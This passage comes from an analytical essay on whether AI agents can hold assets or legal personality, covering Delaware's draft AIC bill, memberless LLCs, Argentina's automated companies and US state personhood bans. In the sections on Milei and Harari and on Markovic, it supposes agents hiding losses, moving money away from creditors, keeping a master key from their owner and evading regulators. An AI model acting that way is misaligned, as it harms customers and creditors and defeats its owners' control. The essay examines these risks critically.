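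The manager's powers are limited because the company can act only within its purpose, which its founding certificate must describe in reasonable detail. A storage AIC could not start trading shares unless its member first amended the certificate. The purpose can be almost anything lawful except banking. Spotlight Delaware, a local news site, asked the bill's principal drafter, John Mark Zeberkiewicz, whether an AIC could run a small nuclear power plant. He said "fair enough" and added that he did not think a company would do that in the real world.

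Under section 81-702 of the draft bill, only the member may start a lawsuit in the company's name. The bill's best-known advocates are John Nay, chief executive of the AI compliance company Norm Ai, and Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez, Delaware's Secretary of State. In *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents* (2026), they instead wrote that an AIC could sue and be sued "at the agent's direction".

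The manager must document every action in a signed record, which for a fast-moving agent would mean an automatic log. The draft also makes it easier to prove fraud and other wrongs that depend on knowledge or intention. It presumes that the AI and the company know any fact that the AI holds or could derive from its structure, abilities and training, and that the AI intended its acts and any consequences a sensible person would have foreseen. If the storage agent told customers that their files had backups when they had none, the customers would not have to prove what was happening inside the model. The presumption of knowledge may be too broad, because a model trained on much of the internet could in some sense derive an enormous number of facts, including warnings that it would never apply to its task.

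### When the owner would have to pay

The owner of an AIC, like the owner of an ordinary LLC, does not owe the company's debts merely by being its member. The AIC adds further protection if the company was "adequately capitalized" when the harmful act took place. In that case, a customer could not hold the owner liable just by arguing that the company was merely the owner's instrument, or that the owner is liable as a principal under agency law.

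That phrase has a five-part definition. The company must be able to continue as a going concern, have enough capital for its line of business and be able to pay its debts as they fall due. Its assets must exceed its liabilities by more than a minimum amount set by the Secretary of State, and it must hold at least that amount in cash or something close to cash. If the minimum were $100,000 and the storage company owed $400,000, the company would need more than $500,000 in assets, including at least $100,000 in cash or something close to it.

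A member who uses the company to commit fraud or a wilful violation of law is liable even if the company has enough capital. The draft defines "willful" broadly enough to include someone who should have known that the conduct was of a prohibited kind. The member is also liable for allowing business that it knew, or should have known, was outside the company's stated purpose. The draft still allows the member to be held responsible under other laws for its own conduct, which could include carelessly choosing an unreliable AI.

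Critics disagree about how much protection would be left. The law professor Ann Lipton questions whether the AIC would protect owners as intended (reported in Jenkins, *Alternative Entities*, 2026). Andrew Baker, a law professor at Berkeley, thinks that the protection looks too generous and that nobody has properly justified it (reported in TechSpot, *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies*, 2026).

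The text gives some support to both. Section 81-402 requires the member to add money whenever the company needs it to stay adequately capitalised, and section 81-403 lets the company's creditors enforce that duty. Suppose the storage company has $600,000 in assets and $400,000 in debts when its agent deletes the files, and a court then awards the customers $3 million. The company passed the test at the time of the deletion, so the member keeps its protection against the instrument and agency arguments. But the company now owes $3.4 million and needs more than $3.5 million in assets. Read literally, the duty to add capital would make the member put in over $2.9 million, and the customers could enforce it. That would defeat the purpose of limited liability, so a court might well read the duty more narrowly. Until the drafters settle the point, neither owners nor customers can know how far limited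 liability protects the owner.

### A trial under supervision

A committee would decide who could form an AIC. Its ten voting members would include Delaware's chief justice, its Attorney General, its Secretary of State and the head of its AI Commission, along with lawyers and people with experience of AI. It would normally have 30 days to decide on an application, though this deadline could sometimes be extended. Nobody could appeal its decision to a court. It could exempt an applicant from particular state rules if the agency in charge of them agreed. Criminal and consumer protection law would still apply.

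Applicants must swear that they have the technical and operational ability to terminate their AI agent when the trial ends, or earlier if the state suspends them. The committee must also judge whether the applicant's plan for ending the test is good enough. This goes further than ordinary company law, under which a court can dissolve a company without asking whether anyone can switch off its software. The draft does not expressly require applicants to demonstrate that they can terminate the agent, which would be stronger evidence than a sworn statement.

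The sandbox would last 30 months, and each company would have up to 24 months to complete its test. The act would expire 36 months after becoming law unless the legislature extended it.

The definitions make the trial narrower than its publicity suggests. The AIC chapter allows an individual to be a member, but the sandbox is open only to Delaware entities, and its definition of an entity excludes individuals. An AIC may test its business only with a "counterparty", which must also be an entity under that definition. Read literally, this means an AIC could sell storage to companies but not a candle to a passer-by, so a shop like Andon Market would not qualify. The drafters may not have meant this, since an AIC must tell each counterparty where to take a consumer complaint.

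The bill was still a draft on 19 November 2026, when Quinn reported that nobody had introduced it in the state legislature. A legislator involved in the work told Spotlight Delaware that the legislature would not consider it until 2027. The bill has already attracted attention in Washington, where James Comer, who chairs the US House Oversight Committee, asked Delaware's governor on 26 October for documents on safety assessments and the industry's involvement. Comer warned that the inquiry could lead to federal limits on state AI initiatives, TechSpot reports.

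### The sponsors' case and its critics

Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez argue that autonomous software will do business whether or not legislators approve. They think a ban would fail, and that without a legal way to operate accountably in the United States, the activity would move offshore or onto anonymous infrastructure that no court can reach. They argue that giving the AI a company makes its conduct visible and gives injured people a definite entity to sue. They add that other business forms, including the modern corporation, were also controversial when new.

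Patrick Callahan, who chaired the Delaware committee that studied the idea, told a June meeting that the investment bank Morgan Stanley already gives AI agents access to stock trading platforms, and that it is unclear who is accountable when such agents go wrong. Morgan Stanley is a poor example, because if its agents make a disastrous trade, the customer can sue the bank, which has far more money than a newly formed AIC.

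The argument about offshore activity has a similar flaw. Joining the sandbox is voluntary, and an operator who wants to stay out of reach of the courts would not volunteer to provide the required capital, records, disclosure and way to stop the agent. The reasons Arbel and colleagues give for eventually making registration compulsory also apply here. The likely applicants are companies that a court could already find, and they would gain protection for their owners. Zeberkiewicz told Spotlight Delaware that this liability shield is the incentive to take part. Jenkins asks why anyone would want to protect the owners of "Skynet", the murderous AI of the *Terminator* films.

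The better argument for the bill is that a trial would produce evidence. Very little is known about how AI-run companies behave when they owe money, face complaints or close down, and the draft would require them to keep records of all three. But it would exempt the records they submit to the state from Delaware's freedom of information law. The committee would have to publish a final report within six months of the last test, but interim reports would be optional. Outsiders would therefore depend largely on the committee's account of the trial.

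The Next Web's *Delaware wants to give AI agents their own legal identity* points out that the public case for the AIC came from the official who would run the programme and the founder of the company building it. Norm Ai leads the partnership developing the framework for industry. Patibanda-Sanchez, as Secretary of State, would chair the committee, appoint two of its other voting members, administer the sandbox and set the minimum capital. She has also spoken of the benefit to the state's revenues. Taxes and fees on companies already bring Delaware more than $2 billion a year, about a third of its revenue, and each AIC would pay $1,000 a year. These interests don't make the proposal wrong, but they are a good reason to let outsiders see the records.

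### Whose authority does the manager use?

An AIC's manager would have derivative authority because the member designates the AI, can alter its structure, abilities and training, can rewrite the company's purpose and can dissolve the company at any time. The one unusual feature is that the operating agreement cannot change the rule that the manager runs the business, so the member could not use the agreement to reserve every pricing decision for themselves. Kurki's investment bank accepted a similar limit on its control of its subsidiary. Like any company, the AIC would own property and owe debts in its own name, and the AI would own nothing.

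The same is true of an A-corp in law, though its owner's practical control is less certain. Arbel and colleagues accept that a human owner could take all the money out as dividends and wind the company up. But an AI with the master key could spend the company's assets however it liked. Arbel and colleagues explain how a manager would cancel a sub-agent's token, but not how the owner would get the master key back from a manager that refused to return it. They also suggest that the owner of a profitable A-corp might pay its AIs a kind of salary by letting them spend some of its assets on their own goals. That authority would still be derivative, because the owner would be granting it. But the AIs would then have money that they were not spending for their owner, which matters to whether AIs might turn on their owners.

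The second position therefore differs from the first mainly over who pays. In both, the agent's powers come from an owner, but under Delaware's draft they could not always be traced to a human being. An AIC's member could be an LLC whose owners appear in no public filing, and the draft does not expressly require the applicant to name them. The draft forbids one AIC from owning another, but an AIC could apparently own an ordinary LLC that owned a second AIC, unless the committee objected. An A-corp's owners, by contrast, must be identifiable humans.

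Delaware's draft provides more carefully for owners who disappear. A member that dies, goes bankrupt or dissolves ceases to be the member. An AIC without a member must close, and the last member's legal representative or a court-appointed receiver can pay the company's debts and distribute what is left. Closing the company does not stop the software, so somebody still has to terminate the agent, and the applicant that swore it could do so may no longer exist.

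## The view that an AI agent may hold assets with no human owner

An AI agent can already control money without any change in the law. Whoever has the private key to a cryptocurrency wallet, a long secret number, can make payments by using it to sign instructions. The computers that run the network check that the signature matches the wallet's address and that the address has enough funds, but they don't check who or what signed. If the storage agent has the key, it can pay the cloud provider itself, and the payment is as final as one made by a human.

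The key lets the agent control the coins but does not make it their legal owner. If a company deployed the agent, the coins belong to the company, even if only the agent knows the key. Supporters of the third position would let the agent own the coins, or let it control a legal entity that owns them, with no human owner in either case.

### Wallets, bank accounts and Truth Terminal

The money in a bank account is a debt the bank owes its customer, so the customer must be able to hold a debt claim. The bank must also identify the customer. An American bank has to collect an individual's name, date of birth, address and identification number. For a company, it generally has to identify someone who controls the business and anyone who owns at least a quarter of it. An AI agent cannot be the customer, though it can operate an account if the customer gives it access.

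Exchanges that turn cryptocurrency into dollars generally have to identify their customers, so an agent acting for nobody must spend its coins with sellers who accept them or find a person to convert them. Tether and Circle, which issue the largest dollar-linked coins, can also freeze the coins at a particular address, but Bitcoin has no issuer that could do this.

Truth Terminal, a chatbot that posts on the social network X, became famous for seeming to have money of its own. Andy Ayrey, a developer in New Zealand, launched it in 2024, and the investor Marc Andreessen sent it $50,000 in bitcoin that summer. In October an anonymous person created a cryptocurrency token based on one of the bot's favourite jokes. The bot promoted the token, and people sent some of the tokens to its wallet. As the price rose, the wallet was soon worth more than a million dollars, and journalists called the bot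 the first AI millionaire.

The bot did not legally own any of this money. Ayrey controlled the wallet and vetted what the bot posted. A gift needs a recipient who can own it, so either Andreessen gave the bitcoin to Ayrey, or Ayrey received it on the understanding that he would spend it on the bot. An ordinary trust for the bot would probably fail, because a trust usually needs a beneficiary who can enforce it. Ayrey has described plans for a non-profit body, run by people, to look after the assets until the law lets the bot hold them itself.

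### A company with no members

A company can own a wallet, so an agent that controlled a company with no human owners would come close to owning the wallet itself. The American law professor Shawn Bayern argued in 2014 that existing LLC statutes make this possible.

In Bayern's method, the founder of the storage business would form an LLC and become its only member. The founder would then sign an operating agreement (the contract that governs how an LLC runs) that commits the company to do whatever the agent decides. Next, the founder would transfer the wallet and the cloud account to the company and resign. The company would still own the wallet and still have to follow the agent's decisions. The agent would therefore control a legal person that could make contracts and bring lawsuits, even though the agent is not a legal person itself.

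Bayern argues that the founder's operating agreement can keep the company in existence after the founder resigns and leaves it with no members. The argument relies on the wording of the Revised Uniform Limited Liability Company Act, a 2006 model statute that a number of states have adopted. Under the act, an LLC dissolves after 90 consecutive days without a member. But an operating agreement can override most of the act's rules, and the 90-day rule is not on the list of exceptions. In a state where this does not work, the founder could form two companies, make each a member of the other and then leave both, leaving each company with the other as its only member.

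Once the founder has left, nobody has the power to amend the agreement or dismiss the agent. The agent's authority was originally delegated, but it becomes undelegated because the person who granted it can no longer withdraw it. The same would happen in Kurki's example of a property tycoon who puts an AI in irrevocable control of a company and walks away.

Matthew Scherer, a lawyer who writes on AI, replied in 2018 that courts would not read the statutes this way. A legislature that enacts a 90-day rule presumably expects companies to have members. The model act also defines an operating agreement as an agreement of the members, so it would be odd for such an agreement to govern a company without members. Bayern answered in 2019 that courts have no easy way to block the method. LLC statutes deliberately give founders great freedom, and a court that blocked one method would leave others open,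 such as keeping a human member who had no power over the business. Both positions are predictions, since no court appears to have ruled on a memberless LLC run by software.

Lynn LoPucki, another American law professor, agreed with Bayern that the method works but considered it dangerous. In *Algorithmic Entities* (2018), LoPucki argued that companies controlled by software would do best in crime and terrorism, where their advantage over companies run by people is greatest because software can't be sent to prison. The software could also trade under the company's identity without anybody realising that no human was in charge. Governments would struggle to stop this because they compete for company registrations, and a company can move to a more lenient jurisdiction.

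The argument about crime is less convincing. A criminal can already run software without a company or hide behind an ordinary shell company, and removing the last owner helps the criminal only if the police would otherwise have found that owner. LoPucki's worry about concealment has held up better. In 2021 Congress passed a law requiring most small companies to report their owners to the US Treasury, but in March 2025 the Treasury exempted companies formed in the United States. A memberless LLC could therefore look like any other in the public records. A bank would be harder to satisfy, because it would ask who controlled the storage company, and the company could not truthfully name anyone. The company could still use cryptocurrency.

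### Argentina's bill

Bayern's method uses a gap that legislators probably did not intend to leave, but the Argentine government has proposed something similar deliberately. Under current Argentine law, El Cronista reported in May 2026, a company must have persons behind it, either human beings or legal entities represented by human beings. On 29 May, President Javier Milei's government sent Congress a bill to overhaul the companies law.

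The bill would create two kinds of company that bear on AI, according to *Draft Bill to Structurally Reform the General Companies Law*, a summary by the Argentine law firm Marval. An automated company would do business through algorithms or AI agents without needing employees, and would have to include the word "Automated" in its name. A DAO company would run on a blockchain through smart contracts, programs that carry out an agreement automatically. *Milei looks to lay the foundations to create ‘non-human companies’* (Pollio, 2026) reports that an automated company would be liable with its own assets for damage its AI agents cause. A lawyer at the advisory firm BDO told Pollio that the law would be the first of its kind in the world.

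The Next Web's *Argentina’s AI-run companies plan still can’t do without humans* (2026) describes the new category as a "non-human corporation" in which human shareholders are optional, and suggests that AI agents could own one with no shareholders. Marval's summary supports a narrower claim. It describes companies without employees, which can still have owners, and says that a company's only member could itself be a single-member company. The chapter on DAO companies assumes that there are members, since the software must admit only those whose identity has been checked. "Optional" may therefore mean only that the immediate shareholder need not be human. But Pablo Serdán, a lawyer Pollio interviewed, reads the bill as giving an AI agent its own legal entity "without requiring a human behind it".

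The Next Web points out that the draft requires humans in several roles, even for a DAO company. A legal representative must act for the company whenever something needs a person's signature. The promoter, who sets the company up, has unlimited liability for its obligations at formation. The company also needs a human compliance officer wherever anti-money-laundering rules apply. Article 260 of the draft also requires a DAO company's administrators to be human.

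These people would be of limited use to the storage customers if the agent ran a DAO company and deleted the files in its second year. The promoter's liability to outsiders ends once the company is properly registered, so it would have ended long before the deletion. The representative signs on the company's behalf but does not owe its debts merely by doing so. The compliance officer's job concerns money laundering. The administrators would be liable if they had acted with intent to harm, abused their powers, or broken the law or the company's rules. Otherwise, the customers could collect only from the company.

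None of these people is necessarily a principal, either. A representative who must sign what the software decides cannot withdraw the software's authority. A company could therefore employ several humans and still leave an AI with undelegated authority, if the company's members were absent or had given up the power to replace the AI.

The draft left a larger gap for automated companies, because it let them use AI for administrative decisions without specifying that a human had to be responsible. The government later began to retreat on this. iProfesional's *El Gobierno dio marcha atrás con las sociedades automatizadas sin participación humana* (2026) reports that Patricia Bullrich, who leads the governing bloc in the Senate, told a committee on 19 August that automated companies would need a responsible person. According to El Día's *Reformar las reformas* (2026), the change would rule out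 automated companies with no human participation.

Bullrich's statements leave it unclear whether a human must control the company. She spoke of "physical, human" control, but also said that a company's administrative body should include at least one juristic person with enough expertise to control automated systems. A juristic person can be another company, so unless the final wording prevents it, one company could supervise another. An injured customer might then have to trace several companies before finding a human.

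A rival bill in Argentina's lower house, the *Régimen de Modernización Societaria, Jurisdicción Ágil y Responsabilidad Humana*, avoids this problem. It would require every automated company to always have a responsible human living in Argentina. If the post stayed empty for more than 30 days, limited liability would be suspended for obligations arising during the vacancy, and the administrators and members who had tolerated the vacancy would have to pay those obligations personally. Companies above a certain size or level of risk would need insurance. If a DAO operated anonymously, whoever actually governed it or profited from it would have unlimited liability. An AI could therefore run the business, but people would have a strong reason not to disappear.

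The government's bill had not become law by late September. iProfesional reported that the full Senate would not consider it before the second week of that month, and ABC Color's *Milei y su plan de crear un "laboratorio de impunidad artificial"* (2026) still called it a bill on 27 September. Experts told EFE, the news agency that supplied the story, that the bill would turn Argentina into a laboratory of artificial impunity.

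### Milei, Harari and the fear of bankruptcy

The historian Yuval Noah Harari attacked the plan soon after its publication. His objection, as The Next Web summarises it, is that a company with no human clearly accountable for its decisions creates the kind of liability gap that company law is supposed to prevent. Mustafa Suleyman, chief executive of Microsoft AI, agreed with Harari and wrote that AI agents deserve no more legal standing than a laptop.

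Milei replied on 18 June in Presidencia de la Nación's *Comunicado Oficial Número 149* (2026). He argued that if AI-run firms are riskier than human-run ones, the case for making them legal persons is stronger, because injured people have a greater need for identifiable assets to claim against. Legal personality gives an organisation its own net worth and puts its legal relationships in one place. If an AI cheated him, Milei would rather have a claim on that net worth than no protection.

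Whether he is right depends on whom the victim could otherwise have sued. Suppose the founder of the storage business owns $2 million in property and carelessly chooses an unreliable agent. If the founder trades without a company, the customers can claim against that property. If the founder forms an automated company with $100,000 in it, the assets are easier to identify, but the customers may be able to claim only the $100,000. The company helps customers who would otherwise face an agent with no traceable owner, but Argentina's register, like Delaware's sandbox, would not attract owners who want to stay hidden.

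A victim also has to prove the claim before collecting anything. Serdán told Pollio that the bill bars anyone from inspecting an AI company's code without a court order, so an injured customer would have to go to court to learn what had gone wrong. If the loss exceeded the company's assets, the victim would bear the rest. Serdán also objects that the only penalty is financial, whereas a court can disqualify a human manager or, in serious cases, send one to prison.

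Milei thinks bankruptcy can replace those punishments. By his account, Harari claims both that an AI will be reckless because it cannot go to prison and that it would do everything it could to avoid bankruptcy, which for it would be like death. Milei finds these claims hard to reconcile. He argues that if bankruptcy is like death for an AI, the AI has more to lose than a human executive and should be more careful to obey the law.

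Milei's deterrent works only if the agent fears bankruptcy far more than it fears losing the company's money. Suppose the storage company has $100,000, and there is a 1% chance that its agent will destroy files worth $3 million. A $5,000 backup system would remove the risk. The expected harm is $30,000, so the backups are well worth buying. But the company can lose no more than $100,000, so its own expected loss is only $1,000, and an agent that cares only about the company's money will not buy them. An agent will buy them if it regards bankruptcy as equivalent to losing more than $500,000, because a 1% chance of that loss outweighs the $5,000 cost.

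An agent with that much fear of bankruptcy might behave badly in other ways. After deleting the files, it would have a reason to hide the loss from customers or move money where creditors could not reach it. If the company were going to fail on Friday anyway, the agent could stake everything on a bet that would probably lose, since losing would leave it no worse off. Harari's two claims are therefore compatible, because an AI could be indifferent to prison and still be willing to break the law to keep operating.

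Bankruptcy may not be like death for an AI agent. Closing the storage company would not delete the model that ran it, and another copy could manage a new company the next day. A court would have to disable the agent, or bar its developer or deployer from using it again, to match the effect of disqualifying a human manager. Some scholars would give AI agents property so that they had something to lose, but bankruptcy deters an agent only if the agent cares about the company that fails.

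Milei and Harari also disagreed about the Dutch East India Company, to which Milei had compared his plan. Harari pointed out that the company burned down the port of Jayakarta in 1619 and then ruled the region as a private empire. Milei answered that the Dutch state had given the company an army and the power to make treaties, whereas a court could dissolve an AI company or seize its assets. The distinction is legally fair, but a court may be unable to enforce its order in practice.

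Harari's objection that no accountable human would remain does not hold for DAO companies, whose administrators would have to be human. It was a reasonable criticism of the rules for automated companies, and Bullrich conceded much of it in August. Ybarra (2026) reports in *Sturzenegger fue al Senado y defendió la creación de sociedades no humanas* that two months earlier Federico Sturzenegger, the minister behind the bill, had told senators there was no reason to think non-human companies would be less safe.

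### Arresting an agent like a ship

Argentina's bill would apply to agents whose backers choose to register a company. Leibo and colleagues propose treating an ownerless agent like a ship when it is already running and nobody answers for it. A court would assign duties to the agent only so that there was something to sanction, and would not need to decide whether the agent was conscious.

If a supplier provides a ship with fuel and nobody pays, the supplier can ask a court at the port to arrest the ship. An owner who comes forward can free it by providing security, such as a bank guarantee, and then contest the claim. If no owner appears, the court can sell the ship and divide the money among the ship's creditors in a fixed order. The buyer takes the ship free of the old claims.

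This procedure would let the storage agent's customers name the agent as the defendant. It might also expose a hidden owner, who would have to come forward or lose the wallet.

One American case partly supports Leibo and colleagues against Alexander and colleagues, who view an arrested ship as merely property with an absent owner. In *The China*, decided in the 1860s, the US Supreme Court held a steamship liable for a collision caused by a pilot whom New York law had forced it to take on. The ship was liable whether or not its owners had done anything wrong. English law has since moved the other way, and in 1997 the House of Lords held that a claim against a ship is in reality a claim against its owners. The owners in *The China* still stood to lose a valuable ship. An ownerless agent has nobody in that position, so seizing its wallet would compensate victims without necessarily giving anyone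 a reason to take more care.

Courts can arrest ships because ships have to enter a port. A court can also reach companies that an AI agent depends on, such as a cloud provider, which could switch the agent off, or an issuer of dollar-linked coins, which could freeze its funds. Bitcoin is much harder to seize if only the agent has the key. Naming property as a defendant does not help a court take control of it. When American prosecutors brought a claim in October 2025 against about 127,000 bitcoin that they linked to fraud in Cambodia, the US government already had the coins in its custody.

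### What an orphaned agent earns

An ownerless agent might have much more money than its creditors can claim. If the storage business earned $800,000 and the customers' losses came to $300,000, somebody would have to decide what happens to the remaining $500,000. Fagan's *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules* considers who should own such "orphan" AI and the value it produces.

When an agent is traceable, Fagan relies on accession, the rule that gives a cow's owner her calf. The owner of the original agent therefore also gets whatever its offspring earn. This rewards whoever invested in the original agent and leaves a suitable person to sue.

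Where nobody can trace the agent, Fagan would switch to a rule of first possession: whoever takes control first becomes the owner. A publisher who gained control of the ownerless newsletter, for example, could repair it, answer complaints and keep the income. That gives the publisher a reason to look after software that might otherwise run unattended for years. Fagan also suggests bounties and subsidies for capturing ownerless agents.

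A first-possession rule could reward hackers when taking control means breaking into a computer system. An owner who had only lost a password might return to find that somebody else owned the business. Property law usually distinguishes lost goods, which still belong to the person who lost them, from abandoned goods, which a finder may keep. It is hard to tell whether software has been lost or abandoned, so a fair rule would probably need public notice and a waiting period before the finder took ownership.

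If a new custodian had to pay everything the agent owed, nobody would claim an agent that had just destroyed $3 million worth of customers' files. But a custodian who took the agent free of its debts could collect money that should have compensated those customers. A workable approach is to follow the maritime procedure, in which a court pays the creditors from the seized assets before a new owner receives anything. The surplus could instead go to the state, much as the property of a dissolved company in England generally passes to the Crown. Private parties would then have less reason to look for orphaned agents, unless the state also paid a bounty.

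## The view that the law should rule out AI personhood

Under any of the first three positions, a court might one day decide that the storage agent owned the wallet. Supporters of the fourth position want legislatures to remove that possibility now. The money would then have to belong to a person, a company or the state, and customers could never sue the agent in its own name.

The neuroscientist Erik Hoel and the physicist Anthony Aguirre make the fullest case for prohibition in *The Rights Monster* (2026). Aguirre is president of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI. Hoel and Aguirre consider the two kinds of legal person separately, asking first whether an AI could deserve the rights of a natural person and then whether it would be wise to make an AI a juristic person.

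### Consciousness and copies

Hoel and Aguirre argue that natural persons have rights because of the kind of being a human is. A human is rational and intelligent, has experiences that can feel good or bad, and remains the same subject of those experiences over time. To have a claim to the same rights, an AI would therefore have to be conscious, meaning that there is something it is like to be that system, and have a unified stream of experience belonging to one lasting self.

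They think the architecture of today's neural networks makes artificial consciousness unlikely, though they don't rule it out. Even a conscious chatbot, they argue, would have the wrong kind of consciousness, and this problem is getting worse as AI systems increasingly work in swarms. Suppose the storage agent makes nine copies of itself for a busy afternoon, collects their results and deletes them. If each copy were a natural person, the agent would have created nine people and killed them by the evening. If all ten were one person, it is hard to say whose experiences that person had. Hoel (2026), in *Here on the threshold of an AI “rights monster”*, points out that voting would be harder still, because AIs with the vote could clone themselves until they outnumbered human voters.

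The argument about copies is very strong against giving AIs votes or a right to life, because those rights depend on nobody being able to mass-produce their holders. It is weaker against letting AIs own property or make contracts, since ten copies could share a wallet much as ten employees share a company's bank account.

The argument about consciousness also depends on a question that may never have an agreed answer. Naaman and Pasquale (2026), in *The Dangerous Politics of AI Consciousness*, argue that no test can show by itself that an AI is conscious, because people will always have to interpret the result. They oppose AI rights too, but their point makes it hard to follow Hoel and Aguirre's recommendation that developers build "qualiaphobic" networks, which would have as little capacity for consciousness as possible, so that denying them rights would be morally consistent. A developer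 could not be sure that a network was qualiaphobic without knowing which theory of consciousness is correct.

Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft AI would avoid the question by having developers stop designing AI to resemble a person. In an August 2025 essay, *We must build AI for people; not to be a person*, he warned about AI that merely seems conscious because it remembers its users, speaks fluently about its feelings and appears to want things. He expected developers to be able to build such systems within a few years, and feared that many users would believe they were conscious and campaign for AI rights and even citizenship. He could later compare an AI agent's legal standing to a laptop's because, in his view, people's attachment to a machine gives it no claim on the law.

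### From a company's rights to an AI's

Companies are juristic persons although none is conscious, so whether an AI is conscious can't settle whether it should be a juristic person. Hoel and Aguirre object to AI personhood because they think almost any rights for AI would lead to wider ones. They call a company run entirely by AI a machine corporation, or M-corp. Hoel notes that companies have acquired many of the rights of people over several centuries, and that an AI in charge of a company would immediately gain the use of them all. American companies can spend money to influence elections, for instance, so an M-corp could too. People also anthropomorphise AIs far more readily than companies, and an AI can argue for its own rights. Hoel expects some AIs to use whatever rights they have to press for more.

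*AI-run companies could copy themselves to dodge the law* (Markovic, 2026) describes a scenario in which thousands of M-corps register in the Marshall Islands, which already registers DAOs, and do business in the United States or the European Union. When regulators pursue one, the group files several court challenges at once, moves assets to sister companies and creates new companies to hold them. Criminals already use shell companies this way, but software could do it faster and on a larger scale. An M-corp also has no executive whom a court could imprison, so it would profit from breaking a rule whenever the expected gain exceeded the expected fine.

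A slippery slope argument needs a mechanism that leads from each step to the next, and Hoel and Aguirre's first step has one. An AI that runs a company can use the company's rights without any new law. But the rights still belong to the company, and an AI could acquire rights of its own only if a legislature or court granted them. The reasons courts have given for extending companies' rights don't transfer easily to software. When the US Supreme Court struck down limits on companies' election spending in *Citizens United* (2010), it treated companies as associations of citizens, so a company without any citizens in it would have a weaker claim to such rights.

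A local vote in Newark, Delaware, gives some support to the worry about copies. The town let companies that owned property vote in referendums, and one property manager cast 31 votes through separate LLCs. Legal persons that are cheap to create can evidently distort a vote, but this case did not become a slippery slope, because the town changed its rules after the first embarrassing result.

Public opinion is another obstacle to wider rights. *Should AIs be people too?* (Brakel, 2026) cites a June 2026 poll in which 77% of registered American voters said that AI should always be a tool under human control. Only 11% thought that advanced systems should eventually be eligible for rights or personhood. A slide toward wider rights therefore looks unlikely in the near future, at least through elected legislatures. But Hoel and Aguirre predict that pressure will come later, as AI becomes more capable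 and more people have AI companions, and a current poll can't refute that.

### A shield for the people behind the machine

A less speculative objection is that people would use an AI with legal personality to shield themselves from liability. Joanna Bryson, Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant raised this problem in *Of, for, and by the people* (2017), and added that the AI could itself violate someone's rights when nobody had an effective way to hold it to account. They accepted that a legislature could easily make an AI a legal person, but thought it a bad idea because any moral interest it might protect was too uncertain to outweigh these problems.

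Governments have also benefited from this kind of shield. A group of states set up the International Tin Council to stabilise the price of tin. In 1985 it ran out of money, owing banks and metal traders hundreds of millions of pounds. The creditors sued the member states, but the House of Lords held that the council alone owed the debts because it was a separate legal person. The states later paid part of the money in a settlement. The storage customers could be in a similar position if the agent were a legal person with no money and its founder were rich.

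Brakel warns that a company could set up an AI entity to take risks the company would not take itself, and let the entity fail if things went wrong. Splitting the business among many such entities would make this more effective. Claudio Zucca of the European Investment Bank writes, in an abstract reproduced in Legal Theory Blog's *Zucca on Personhood for AI Entities* (2026), that AI entities would cost almost nothing to create, so owners could divide their activity among many that each held very little money. Minimum capital requirements for each entity would then be ineffective.

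*Debunking Robot Rights Metaphysically, Ethically, and Legally* (2024) argues more broadly that robot rights resemble corporate rights much more than human rights, and that talk of sentient machines risks protecting today's AI companies from legal accountability.

*Humans Have Rights. Machines Do Not* (Schneier, 2026) shows that companies have already invoked rights to resist claims over their chatbots. A mother sued Character.AI over the suicide of her fourteen-year-old son, who had been talking to the company's chatbot for months. The company argued that the chatbot's words were speech that users had a constitutional right to receive, and that product liability law did not cover the chatbot because it was a service. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida declined to dismiss the case on either ground. OpenAI has also raised a free speech defense in a case about a sixteen-year-old's suicide.

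These cases show that companies will use whatever legal protection they can, but they are poor evidence for banning AI personhood. Character.AI's argument relied on its users' rights and did not require its chatbot to be a person, so a ban would not have blocked it.

### What the American bans cover

In 2022, Tammy Nichols, a member of the Idaho House of Representatives, introduced the first American bill to ban AI personhood. *Legislating Nonpersonhood* (2026) recounts her warning to colleagues about orangutans with legal rights, trees that own themselves and brothels staffed by robots. AI was a secondary target of the early bills, which were mostly a reaction to the "rights of nature" movement, which wants the law to treat rivers and other natural objects as persons.

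*Can AI be conscious in Ohio* reports that legislators in twelve states have introduced bills that deny AI personhood, consciousness or both, and that Idaho, North Dakota, Utah and Tennessee have passed them. Many of the bills have nearly identical wording. Their supporters' motives include religious belief, concern about children's attachment to chatbots and fear that companies will blame their software.

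Idaho's statute, reproduced in *Idaho Legislation*, provides that "artificial intelligence, nonhuman animals, and inanimate objects shall not be granted personhood". The ban does not take legal personality from any company or other body that Idaho law recognised before 1 July 2022. An AI therefore can't be a person in Idaho, but an ordinary company with an AI in charge still can, because the company is not the AI.

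North Dakota reached the same result in April 2023, when it enacted a law excluding AI from its statutory definition of a person. The definition still includes organisations. The law's sponsor, Cole Christensen, said in *US States Target AI With a Medley of Regulatory Measures* (Bloomberg Law, 2023) that AI had expanded over the past year in ways nobody could have anticipated.

The Utah Legislature's *Utah Legal Personhood Amendments* (2024) forbid any governmental entity from "granting or recognizing legal personhood" in AI and various other non-humans. *Utah Court Case Over State Law Regarding “Personhood” for Nonhuman Intelligences* reports that the Nonhuman Rights Project, an animal rights group, has challenged the law as unconstitutional, and suggests that the law may stop an AI from forming a corporation or filing a lawsuit. If so, the storage agent couldn't found its own company in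 Utah. A human could still found one, put the agent in charge and resign, if Bayern is right that an LLC can survive without members.

Ruling out AI personhood would have little effect on Delaware's draft bill, since an AIC would be the legal person and its AI manager would own nothing. Hoel and Aguirre accept this limitation. Markovic explains that the existing state bans offer little protection against M-corps because an M-corp would be an ordinary company run by software.

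Ohio's House Bill 469, still pending in June 2026, would go further. The Institute for Family Studies' *Artificial Intelligence and Theories of Personhood* (2026) quotes its rule against giving an AI "the status of person or any form of legal personhood". The bill would also declare that AI is not conscious, forbid AI systems from owning property, including financial accounts and digital assets, and bar them from serving as a company's officer, director or manager. An Ohio company could still use the storage agent to set prices, but its manager would have to be human. The bill might not stop a Delaware company with an AI manager from selling storage in Ohio, because American courts normally let the state where a company was formed decide who may manage it.

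Oklahoma's House passed a ban on AI personhood by 94 votes to 2 in March 2026. Its sponsor, Cody Maynard, had said that AI "should not have any more rights than a hammer would" (quoted in SAN's *States rush to deny AI personhood*). In September, Kentucky Representative Adrielle Camuel proposed a bill under which AI could not be considered a person or used as a shield from criminal liability (James, 2026, *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'*). The liability provision may matter more, because it would stop people from escaping responsibility by blaming an AI. California's Assembly Bill 316 already stops defendants in civil cases from blaming an AI's autonomy, without deciding whether an AI is a person.

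### Europe's electronic persons

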